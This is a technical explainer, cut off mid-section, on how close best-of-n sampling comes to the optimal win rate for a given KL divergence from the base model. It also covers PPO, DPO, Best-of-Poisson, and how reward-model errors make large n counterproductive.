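# How close best-of-n sampling comes to the best possible win rate for a given KL divergence

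## Best-of-n sampling, win rate and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. Given a text prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and normally draws one at random from that distribution. In best-of-n sampling, it draws n answers, and the user gets the one that a second model, the reward model, scores highest. The reward model is a learned function that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one.

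The method is simple and remains common. Meta used best-of-n answers as training examples for its Llama 2 models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, also point to its use as a baseline in work on test-time computation and as a way of jailbreaking models, or getting them past their safety training. But the model has to generate n answers for every one that reaches the user, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call impractical even for moderate n. The usual alternative is to train the model itself. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that hardly any method can improve on best-of-n by one common standard, which weighs how much the answers improve against how far they move from what the original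 model would write.

### From n draws to a new distribution

The language model that supplies the answers is the base model, $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently from $\pi_0$.
2. Compute the reward $r(x,y_i)$ of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest reward.

Suppose four answers drawn from the base model score 2, 10, 1 and 3. Best-of-4 returns the second. Another run on the same prompt might return a different answer, so best-of-n defines a probability distribution over answers, just as the base model does. Any rule that gives such a distribution for each prompt is a policy, $\pi$. Best-of-n changes how often each answer is returned without changing the base model itself.

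For example, a base model might have only four possible answers to a prompt, A to D, with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a probability of one quarter each. Best-of-2 draws two answers and keeps the one with the higher reward. Of the 16 equally likely ordered pairs, only one (A followed by A) gives A, while three give B, five give C and seven give D.

### Average reward, win rate and drift

The simplest measure of a policy is its average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$. In the toy case, the average reward is 4 for the base model and 5.75 for best-of-2.

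The win rate is the probability that the policy's answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model, with a tie counting one half:

$$W(\pi)=\Pr\big[r(x,y)>r(x,z)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr\big[r(x,y)=r(x,z)\big],\qquad y\sim\pi,\; z\sim\pi_0.$$

The base model's win rate against itself is therefore one half. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate to average reward because preference judgements show which of two answers is better but not by how much. Such judgements therefore determine the reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. Average reward depends on the choice of transformation, but win rate does not. If answer D scored 4 instead of 10, best-of-2 would raise the average reward by 0.625 instead of 1.75, but its win rate would not change.

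Either measure is only as good as the reward function used to compute it. When a reward model poorly tracks the quality people care about, its scores can keep rising while that quality falls, a problem known as over-optimization. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *InfAlign* that experimenters often compute the win rate with a different judge from the reward model they optimized.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

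$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers and measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Best-of-2 multiplies the probability of answer A by 1/4 and that of D by 7/4; with B and C included, the KL divergence is 0.174 nats. A policy that always returned D would have a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If a policy wrote answers the base model never writes, its KL divergence would be infinite. This cannot happen with best-of-n, because every answer it returns is drawn from the base model. Published figures average the KL divergence over many prompts.

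Developers want a small KL divergence because a reward usually covers only part of what they value in a model. Someone who tunes a model to write more helpful replies still wants it to reason as well as before, and a reward for helpfulness may not protect that ability. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept the base model's capabilities. Balashankar and colleagues argue that a penalty on KL divergence in effect trains the model on its old and new tasks together, and they prove this for log-linear models, a simple class of models. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the base model's usual answers, where the reward model is accurate, and also keeps the answers varied.

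Some direct evidence links drift of this kind to lost abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much worse they became at earlier ones. In one experiment, they took a small image network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and items of clothing, and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Whichever training method they used, the drop in its performance on clothing followed a single curve in the KL divergence, and a quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation. In language models of 3 billion parameters, the same kind of fit explained 71 percent. These results are fair support for the practice, but *RL's Razor* averages the log ratio over the base model's answers, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, whereas work on best-of-n averages it over the new policy's. KL divergence is not symmetric,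 so the two directions can give very different values.

### The quantile score

Win rate has a second form that is much easier to work with. The quantile score of an answer, $u$, is the share of the base model's answers that it beats, again with ties counting one half:

$$u(x,y)=\Pr_{z\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{z\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big].$$

An answer with a score of 0.9 beats 90 percent of what the base model would write for that prompt. Beirami and colleagues, who call this score the calibrated reward, show that the win rate of any policy equals the average quantile score of its answers. The proof takes two lines. Hold the policy's answer $y$ fixed, average over the base model's answer $z$, and only then average over $y$:

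$$\begin{aligned}W(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_0}\Big[\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)>r(x,z)\}+\tfrac12\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)=r(x,z)\}\Big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big].\end{aligned}$$

In the toy case the quantities are these:

| Answer | Reward | Quantile score | Base probability | Best-of-2 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/8 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| B | 2 | 3/8 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
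| C | 3 | 5/8 | 4/16 | 5/16 |
| D | 10 | 7/8 | 4/16 | 7/16 |

Multiplying each quantile score by its base probability and adding the results gives one half. Using the best-of-2 probabilities instead gives 84/128, a win rate of 65.6 percent.

The identity expresses win rate as the average of a single score, so any result about maximizing an average reward also applies to win rate, with $u$ in place of $r$. If draws from the base model never tie, their quantile scores are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. Best-of-n then amounts to drawing n uniform random numbers and keeping the largest.

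### The objective that PPO and DPO pursue

Training methods put reward and drift into one quantity to maximize, the KL-regularized objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The positive constant $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of drift. The policy that maximizes $J$ has an exact formula,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

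This is exponential tilting: take the base model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, and rescale so that they add up to one. To see why it is the solution, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into $J$. What comes out is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Maximizing $J$ is therefore the same as minimizing a KL divergence to the ideal policy $\pi^*$. *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 paper on forgetting, describes reinforcement learning this way and describes supervised fine-tuning as minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

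In the toy case, setting $\beta$ to 10 raises the probability of answer D from 25 to 43 percent and the average reward from 4 to 5.44, with a KL divergence of 0.075 nats. Halving $\beta$ to 5 raises the probability of D to 62 percent and the average reward to 7.01, with a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. This calculation is infeasible for a real language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Training methods therefore adjust the network's weights so that its distribution approaches $\pi^*$.

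Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates on those samples. The updates make choices that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. A second learned function typically estimates the expected outcome, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. To limit how much the policy changes in one round of updates, PPO compares each choice's probability with its value when the samples were drawn, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. For language models, developers have PPO maximize the reward model's score minus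 $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, which keeps the policy close to the base model over the whole run.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same $\pi^*$ with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the tilting formula so that it expresses the reward through the policy, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards, $\sigma$ being the logistic function. $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from recorded pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

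$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. Gui and colleagues observe that PPO's and DPO's objectives have the same tilted solution if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. With finite data and imperfect optimization, neither method is guaranteed to reach it.

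### Reading a frontier plot

Researchers compare these methods by plotting each policy's win rate or average reward against its KL divergence from the base model. On a win-rate plot, the base model is at zero KL and a win rate of one half. Raising n moves best-of-n up and to the right, and lowering $\beta$ does the same for a tilted policy. If two policies have the same KL divergence, the higher one has improved more over the base model.

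The frontier is the curve of the highest value that any policy can attain at each KL divergence. For average reward, the tilted policies make up this frontier. A policy with the same KL divergence as $\pi^*$ and a higher average reward would have a higher $J$, but $\pi^*$ already has the highest. In the toy case, the tilted policy with a $\beta$ of about 6.7 has the same KL divergence as best-of-2, 0.174 nats. Its average reward is 6.23 and best-of-2's is 5.75, so best-of-2 lies about half a unit of reward below the frontier. The curve also flattens as it rises. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss gives the mean of their average rewards at no more than the mean of their KL divergences, so each further nat adds no more reward than the one before.

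Many papers use "frontier" in a weaker sense, to mean the best results that one method reached in an experiment. Rafailov and colleagues plotted such frontiers for models that continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 22 training runs at various settings and measuring every 100 steps. The DPO runs earned more reward than the PPO runs at every KL divergence, so DPO was the better optimizer in that test. The plot doesn't show how much more reward was possible at the same KL divergence.

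When the quantile score $u$ replaces $r$, the tilted policies, proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{u/\beta}$, have the highest win rate possible at their KL divergence. Best-of-n has no $\beta$ and doesn't calculate drift. How far does its win rate fall short of this maximum at the same KL divergence?

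## The argument that best-of-n is close to optimal

For every n, the win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the highest that any policy can have at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues found this by calculating the exact curves for both win rates. Both calculations are short and use a single number between 0 and 1, the quantile score $u$.

The calculations assume that the base model never produces two answers with the same reward, so the quantile scores of its answers are uniform between 0 and 1. Real models can repeat answers, but Gui and colleagues consider the assumption mild when each individual answer has a low probability (the section on tied and repeated answers gives the corrections). The calculations also assume that the reward used to choose among the n draws determines the win rate, which makes the reward model's ranking correct by definition.

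### The highest win rate at a given KL divergence

Win rate is the average of $u$, so the candidates for the optimum are the base model's exponential tiltings by $u$. With $c$ for $1/\beta$, they are

$$\pi_c(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{c\,u(x,y)}}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\int_0^1 e^{cu}\,du=\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

Unlike the normalizing constant for a general reward, $Z(c)$ is easy to compute and has the same value for every prompt.

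The identity that showed why exponential tilting maximizes the KL-regularized objective also holds with $u$ as the reward. For any policy $\pi$ with a finite KL divergence from the base model, it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-c\,W(\pi)+\log Z(c).$$

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_c$. Rearranging gives an upper limit on the win rate, a case of the Gibbs variational inequality:

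$$W(\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log Z(c)}{c}.$$

The tilted policy $\pi_c$ reaches this limit. If $\pi$ has the same KL divergence from the base model as $\pi_c$ does, its shortfall is exactly

$$W(\pi_c)-W(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)}{c}.$$

The argument does not depend on how $\pi$ was produced, so it applies equally to a network trained with PPO or DPO, a search procedure, and a policy that favours short answers for reasons unrelated to the reward.

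The abstract of Gui and colleagues' paper claims only that best-of-n is essentially optimal within a class of policies that reweight the base model's answers by an increasing function of the reward. Their proof takes the maximum over all policies, so it supports the same claim for all policies. The proof uses a standard identity. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this identity for a finite set of answers, with the same expression for the shortfall. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves it for general probability distributions, which covers a continuous score such as $u$.

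The frontier's formulas follow from $Z(c)$. Differentiating $\log Z(c)$ with respect to $c$ gives the average of $u$ under $\pi_c$, which is its win rate:

$$W(\pi_c)=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c.$$

Putting $\pi=\pi_c$ into the identity makes the left side zero and leaves the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_0)=c\,W(\pi_c)-\log Z(c)=\frac{c}{1-e^{-c}}-1-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

These two expressions are Gui and colleagues' Theorem 1, slightly rearranged. As $c$ increases from zero, the win rate rises from one half towards 1 and the KL divergence rises from zero without limit, so for every KL divergence, one of the tilted policies achieves the best possible win rate. At $c=5$, for instance, the win rate is 80.7 percent and the KL divergence is 0.650 nats.

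### The win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n

The largest of n uniform random numbers is below $u$ only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile score, $n\,u^{n-1}$. The base model's density is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer with quantile score $u$ by $n\,u^{n-1}$. For n = 10, this factor is 10 for the very best answers, 3.9 for an answer that beats 90 percent of the base model's, and 0.02 for a median one.

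The factor depends only on an answer's rank, so one can estimate it by drawing more answers from the base model and counting how many score lower. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this method to estimate how well best-of-n would do with models that return text but not its probability.

The win rate is the average of $u$ under the new density:

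$$W_n=\int_0^1 u\cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Beirami and colleagues derive the same value without an integral. We draw n + 1 answers from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n, and use the last as its opponent. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n loses only when the opponent's answer is the best, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1).

For the KL divergence, average the logarithm of the factor over the winner's score. The average of $\log u$ under the density $n\,u^{n-1}$ is $-1/n$, so

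$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\big[\log n+(n-1)\log u\big]\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gui and colleagues' Theorem 2 consists of these two results. Beirami and colleagues eliminate n from them to show that best-of-n reaches a win rate $w$ at a KL divergence of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}+\frac1w-2$.

Under the no-ties assumption, a developer therefore knows the KL divergence before drawing any answers. Gui and colleagues count this as a practical advantage over methods that penalize drift during training. Those methods have to estimate the KL divergence from a limited sample, and the optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate.

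### The size of the gap

We can compare the curves by finding the $c$ at which the optimal policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-n, then subtracting the win rates. For n = 2, the KL divergence is $\log 2-\tfrac12$, or 0.193 nats, and the matching $c$ is 2.289. At that $c$, the optimal win rate is 67.59 percent, compared with 66.67 percent for best-of-2.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate (%) | Highest possible win rate (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Share of the possible gain over 50% |
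|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.67 | 67.59 | 0.92 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 0.432 | 75.00 | 75.64 | 0.64 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.00 | 80.40 | 0.40 | 98.7% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.89 | 88.97 | 0.08 | 99.8% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12 | 94.13 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, as Gui and colleagues report, and shrinks quickly as n grows. The claim that it stays below one point comes from evaluating the exact formulas, not from experiments.

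The same gap looks larger when measured in KL divergence instead of win rate. The optimal policy reaches best-of-2's win rate of 66.67 percent at 0.173 nats, so best-of-2 has about 12 percent more KL divergence than that win rate requires. At n = 8, the excess is about 0.6 percent.

The two policies choose noticeably different answers even where their win rates are close. At a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, best-of-2 takes 4 percent of its answers from the bottom fifth of the base model's range and 36 percent from the top fifth, while the optimal policy takes 6.6 percent and 41 percent. The optimal policy's additional top answers make up for its additional bottom ones.

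Rewind-and-repeat, another sensible way of selecting answers, falls further below the optimum than best-of-n. This method, which Beirami and colleagues also analyse, draws answers until one reaches a fixed reward. If a fraction $q$ of the base model's answers qualify, the KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$ and the win rate is $1-q/2$. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the win rate is 58.8 percent, almost nine percentage points below the optimum. At that of best-of-8, it is 85.0 percent, four points below. Rewind-and-repeat treats all answers above its threshold alike, whereas best-of-n favours better answers at every level.

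For large n, the gap has a simple approximation. Once $c$ is large, $e^{-c}$ is negligible, and the frontier's formulas reduce to a win rate of $1-1/c$ and a KL divergence of $\log c-1$. Setting the latter equal to that of best-of-n gives

$$\log c-1=\log n-1+\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=n\,e^{1/n}\approx n+1+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

The gap is the difference between the two policies' chances of losing:

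$$\frac{1}{n+1}-\frac1c=\frac{c-(n+1)}{c\,(n+1)}\approx\frac{1}{2n(n+1)^2}.$$

At n = 8 this gives 0.077 points, and the exact figure is 0.079. Each doubling of n divides the gap by roughly eight. The approximation is poor for very small n. At n = 2 it gives 2.8 points, three times the true value.

### Where best-of-n is weakest

The table begins at n = 2, but the formulas for best-of-n also work for n between 1 and 2. Beirami and colleagues extend the best-of-n distribution to real n. They note that it is not immediately clear how to sample from this extension, though methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n use it. Over real n, the gap peaks at about 0.95 points near n = 1.8 and falls to zero as n approaches 1, where both policies become the base model.

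The share of the possible gain keeps falling, however. Set $n=1+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ small. Best-of-n then gains about $\varepsilon/4$ over a win rate of one half, at a KL divergence of about $\varepsilon^2/2$. For small $c$, the optimal policy gains about $c/12$ at a KL divergence of about $c^2/24$. The two divergences match when $c=2\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$, and the ratio of the gains is

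$$\frac{\varepsilon/4}{2\sqrt3\,\varepsilon/12}=\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\approx0.866.$$

Best-of-n therefore achieves only about 87 percent of the available improvement in win rate when it is very close to the base model. At 0.01 nats, it wins 53.6 percent of the time and the optimal policy wins 54.1 percent. The absolute gap is small because little improvement is possible at such a low KL divergence. Equivalently, in this limit best-of-n has a third more KL divergence than the optimal policy with the same win rate.

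The figure of 87 percent is a correlation. Any slight change to the base model gives the quantile score a density $1+\varepsilon g(u)$, where $g$ averages to zero. The gain in win rate is $\varepsilon$ times the covariance of $u$ with $g(u)$, and the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of $g(u)$. Eliminating $\varepsilon$ gives

$$W-\tfrac12\approx\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{6}}\;\mathrm{corr}\big(u,g(u)\big).$$

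The 6 comes from the variance of a uniform score, which is 1/12. The gain is largest when $g$ is perfectly correlated with $u$, which means $g$ is an increasing linear function of $u$. The optimal policy satisfies this, because for small $c$ its density is close to $1+c(u-\tfrac12)$.

Best-of-n has a different $g$. Its density is $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, an exponential tilting by $\log u$ instead of $u$. For $n$ near 1, $g(u)$ is $1+\log u$. The covariance of $u$ and $\log u$ is 1/4, the variance of $\log u$ is 1, and their correlation is $\sqrt3/2$.

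Best-of-n exactly maximizes the average of $\log u$, rather than the win rate, because the Gibbs argument shows that no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the densities of best-of-n and a tilted policy and shows that they are identical only if the reward is a multiple of $\log u$ plus a constant.

The logarithm gives too much weight to distinctions among bad answers. On the log scale, the gap between the 1st and 2nd percentiles is as large as the gap between the median and the best answer, but the first is worth one percentage point of win rate and the second is worth fifty. This mismatch matters less as n grows, because the winners then cluster near $u=1$, where $\log u$ is almost exactly $u-1$, so tilting by either function gives nearly the same result.

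### Drawing a random number of answers

Choosing the number of draws at random removes the weakness. Suppose a biased coin decides, for each prompt, whether to return a single draw or the better of two, with probability $p$ for two. The quantile score then has density

$$(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot2u=1+p(2u-1).$$

It differs from 1 by a linear function of $u$, which is the optimal shape under the correlation formula. So as $p$ approaches zero, the coin toss achieves all of the possible gain, while a fixed fractional n would achieve only 87 percent. The coin toss is also easy to carry out, unlike a fractional n.

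Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proposed a method of this kind that works at every level of drift. They call it Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number $N'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, takes $N'+1$ answers from the base model, and returns the one with the highest reward. The extra draw guarantees at least one answer. The chance that the winner's quantile score is below $u$ is $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, which gives the density

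$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

For small $\mu$ this is approximately $1+\mu(2u-1)$, again a straight line. The win rate and KL divergence are

$$W=1-\frac1\mu+\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu^2},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log(\mu+1)-1+\frac{e^{-(\mu+1)}}{\mu}\big[\mathrm{Ei}(\mu+1)-\mathrm{Ei}(1)\big],$$

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard special function. An antiderivative printed in Khalaf and colleagues' proof is incorrect, but both of these final formulas are right.

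With $\mu$ at about 1.47, Best-of-Poisson has the same KL divergence as best-of-2. Its win rate is 67.58 percent, about 0.01 percentage points below the optimum. Khalaf and colleagues state that its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal policy with the same win rate. Evaluating their formulas across the range of $\mu$ gives a maximum excess of about 0.0007 nats, a tenth of that bound. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a later paper on related sampling methods, also describes Best-of-Poisson as a close approximation to the tilted policy when rewards are uniform.

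A small change makes the method exact. Draw the number of answers $N$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $c$, and if it comes out as zero, draw the number again instead of adding one. The probability of each $n\ge1$ is then $c^n/\big(n!\,(e^c-1)\big)$. Averaging the best-of-n densities with these weights gives

$$\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{c^n}{n!\,(e^c-1)}\,n\,u^{n-1}=\frac{c}{e^c-1}\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{(cu)^k}{k!}=\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1},$$

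and this is $e^{cu}/Z(c)$, the density of the optimal policy itself. Khalaf and colleagues call the tilted distribution impossible to realize in practice, which is a fair description when the tilt uses an arbitrary reward. With the quantile score and no ties, anyone who can sample from the base model and rank the results can draw from it directly.

The improvement takes extra draws. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, Best-of-Poisson needs 2.47 draws on average, and the exact version needs 2.55. For large n, the exact version needs about one more draw than best-of-n. If computation is the main constraint, a fixed number of draws is better, because the win rate $n/(n+1)$ rises more slowly as n grows, so varying n lowers the average. Best-of-Poisson with an average of two draws wins 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for best-of-2, though its KL divergence is also lower.

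### One curve for every prompt

Published win rates and KL divergences are averages over many prompts, so the argument must also cover policies that change the model a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Under the no-ties assumption, this unevenness always lowers the attainable win rate for a given average KL divergence.

The distribution of rewards varies from prompt to prompt, but the base model's quantile scores are uniformly distributed on every prompt. The frontier and the best-of-n curve depend only on that uniform distribution, so neither changes from prompt to prompt.

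It follows that the Gibbs inequality holds with the same $Z(c)$ for every prompt. Averaging both sides over the prompts gives

$$\overline{W}(\pi)\le\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log Z(c)}{c},$$

where the bars stand for averages over prompts. A policy reaches the limit only if it equals $\pi_c$ on every prompt, with the same $c$ throughout. Equal $c$ means equal KL divergence, so the best policy divides its total drift evenly.

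The reason is that the frontier flattens as the drift grows. Since $\mathrm{KL}=cW-\log Z(c)$ and the derivative of $\log Z(c)$ is $W$, a small increase in $c$ changes the KL divergence by $c$ times the change in win rate, so the slope of the frontier is $1/c$. Win rate rises by about 44 points per nat at the KL divergence of best-of-2, and by about 11 at that of best-of-8. Moving some drift from a prompt with a lot of it to one with little therefore raises the average win rate.

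Best-of-n with the same n for every prompt divides its drift evenly across prompts. Suppose a developer averages two and a half draws per prompt. Two draws on half the prompts and three on the rest give a win rate of 70.8 percent at an average drift of 0.313 nats. One draw on half the prompts and four on the rest use the same number of draws and slightly more drift, 0.318 nats, but the win rate is only 65.0 percent. The even division is best for win rate because win rate depends on drift in the same way for every prompt. It may not be best for average reward, because extra draws can raise the reward much more on a prompt whose answers vary widely in quality.

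## The argument that best-of-n is suboptimal when the reward model is wrong

The near-optimality result assumes that the reward model ranks answers correctly, but real reward models rank some wrongly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can then get a much lower average true reward than another method with the same access to the base model and the reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate instead and find that best-of-n is optimal, though in a weaker sense than in the one-percentage-point result. In both papers, too large an n does harm.

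### Why errors matter more as n grows

Suppose that one in a thousand of the base model's answers has a flaw that makes it worse than every unflawed answer, and that the reward model scores these flawed answers highest but otherwise ranks answers correctly. This reward model orders 99.8 percent of answer pairs correctly, so it would do very well in an ordinary test. But best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

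| n | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.9% | 36.8% |

Each extra draw improves the unflawed answers by less than the one before, while the chance of a flawed answer keeps growing. The true win rate peaks near n = 31. Beyond about n = 690 it is below one half, so the user would do better with a single draw. The exact formula $n/(n+1)$ still holds, but only for the win rate according to the reward model.

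Average reward adds a further problem, because the size of each error matters as well as its frequency. Write $\hat r$ for the proxy reward that the reward model computes and $r^*$ for the true reward. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean-squared error on the base model's answers,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big].$$

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is now the quantile score under the proxy reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error among the answers it returns:

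$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[n\,u^{n-1}\,|\hat r-r^*|\big]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}\,\varepsilon.$$

For large n, the returned answers can have an average error of about $\sqrt{n/2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. At n = 100, this is about $7\varepsilon$.

Errors of this order are possible. Suppose one answer in $n$ is worth 0, all the others are worth $a$, and the reward model scores the worthless ones slightly above $a$. The mean-squared error is then about $a^2/n$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2$ gives $a=\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Best-of-$n$ returns a worthless answer about 63 percent of the time, so it loses $0.63\,\varepsilon\sqrt n$ on average. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $n=100$, one answer in a hundred is overrated by 0.5, and best-of-100 loses 0.32 on average, compared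 with 0.005 for the base model.

### What best-of-n loses in average reward

Huang and colleagues state their results as regret against a comparator, a policy $\rho$ that one would like to match. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]$. How hard $\rho$ is to match depends on its coverage coefficient,

$$C(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

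which is 1 if $\rho$ is the base model and grows as $\rho$ favours answers that the base model rarely gives. No method can guarantee a small regret if the reward model is poor. For any method and any coverage level $C\ge16$ that some policy can reach, there is a case in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$.

For best-of-n, they prove an upper limit with two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and $R$, it is

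$$\frac{R\,C(\rho)}{n}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The second term is the loss from reward errors derived above. The first is the loss from drawing too few answers. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $C/n$ of the comparator's answers are more than $n$ times as likely under $\rho$ as under the base model. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$, so it cannot match the comparator's probability on these answers, and the loss on each may be as large as $R$.

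Raising n lowers the first term and raises the second. With $R$ set to 1, the two balance when n is about $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. The corresponding lower bounds show that the regret can be this large. For each n, best-of-n has regret of order $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ in some case with bounded coverage (up to logarithms), and regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in some case. So no choice of n guarantees regret of order $\varepsilon$, which the general limit does not rule out. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times as large as $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants.

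These lower bounds may use a different case for each n, so they do not imply that the regret of one particular reward model follows a square-root curve. In the example of the worthless answers, the regret could never exceed $a$, however large n became. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on regret that stays finite as n grows. Once n is large enough, best-of-n returns an answer with the highest proxy reward, and further draws change nothing. But the bound depends on the largest reward error on any answer instead of the mean-squared error, and it multiplies that error by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the base model's probability of giving a top-scoring answer. If $p$ is one in a million, the factor is at least 1,000. For long texts $p$ is usually far smaller, and the bound then exceeds the whole range of the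 reward.

### A chi-squared penalty

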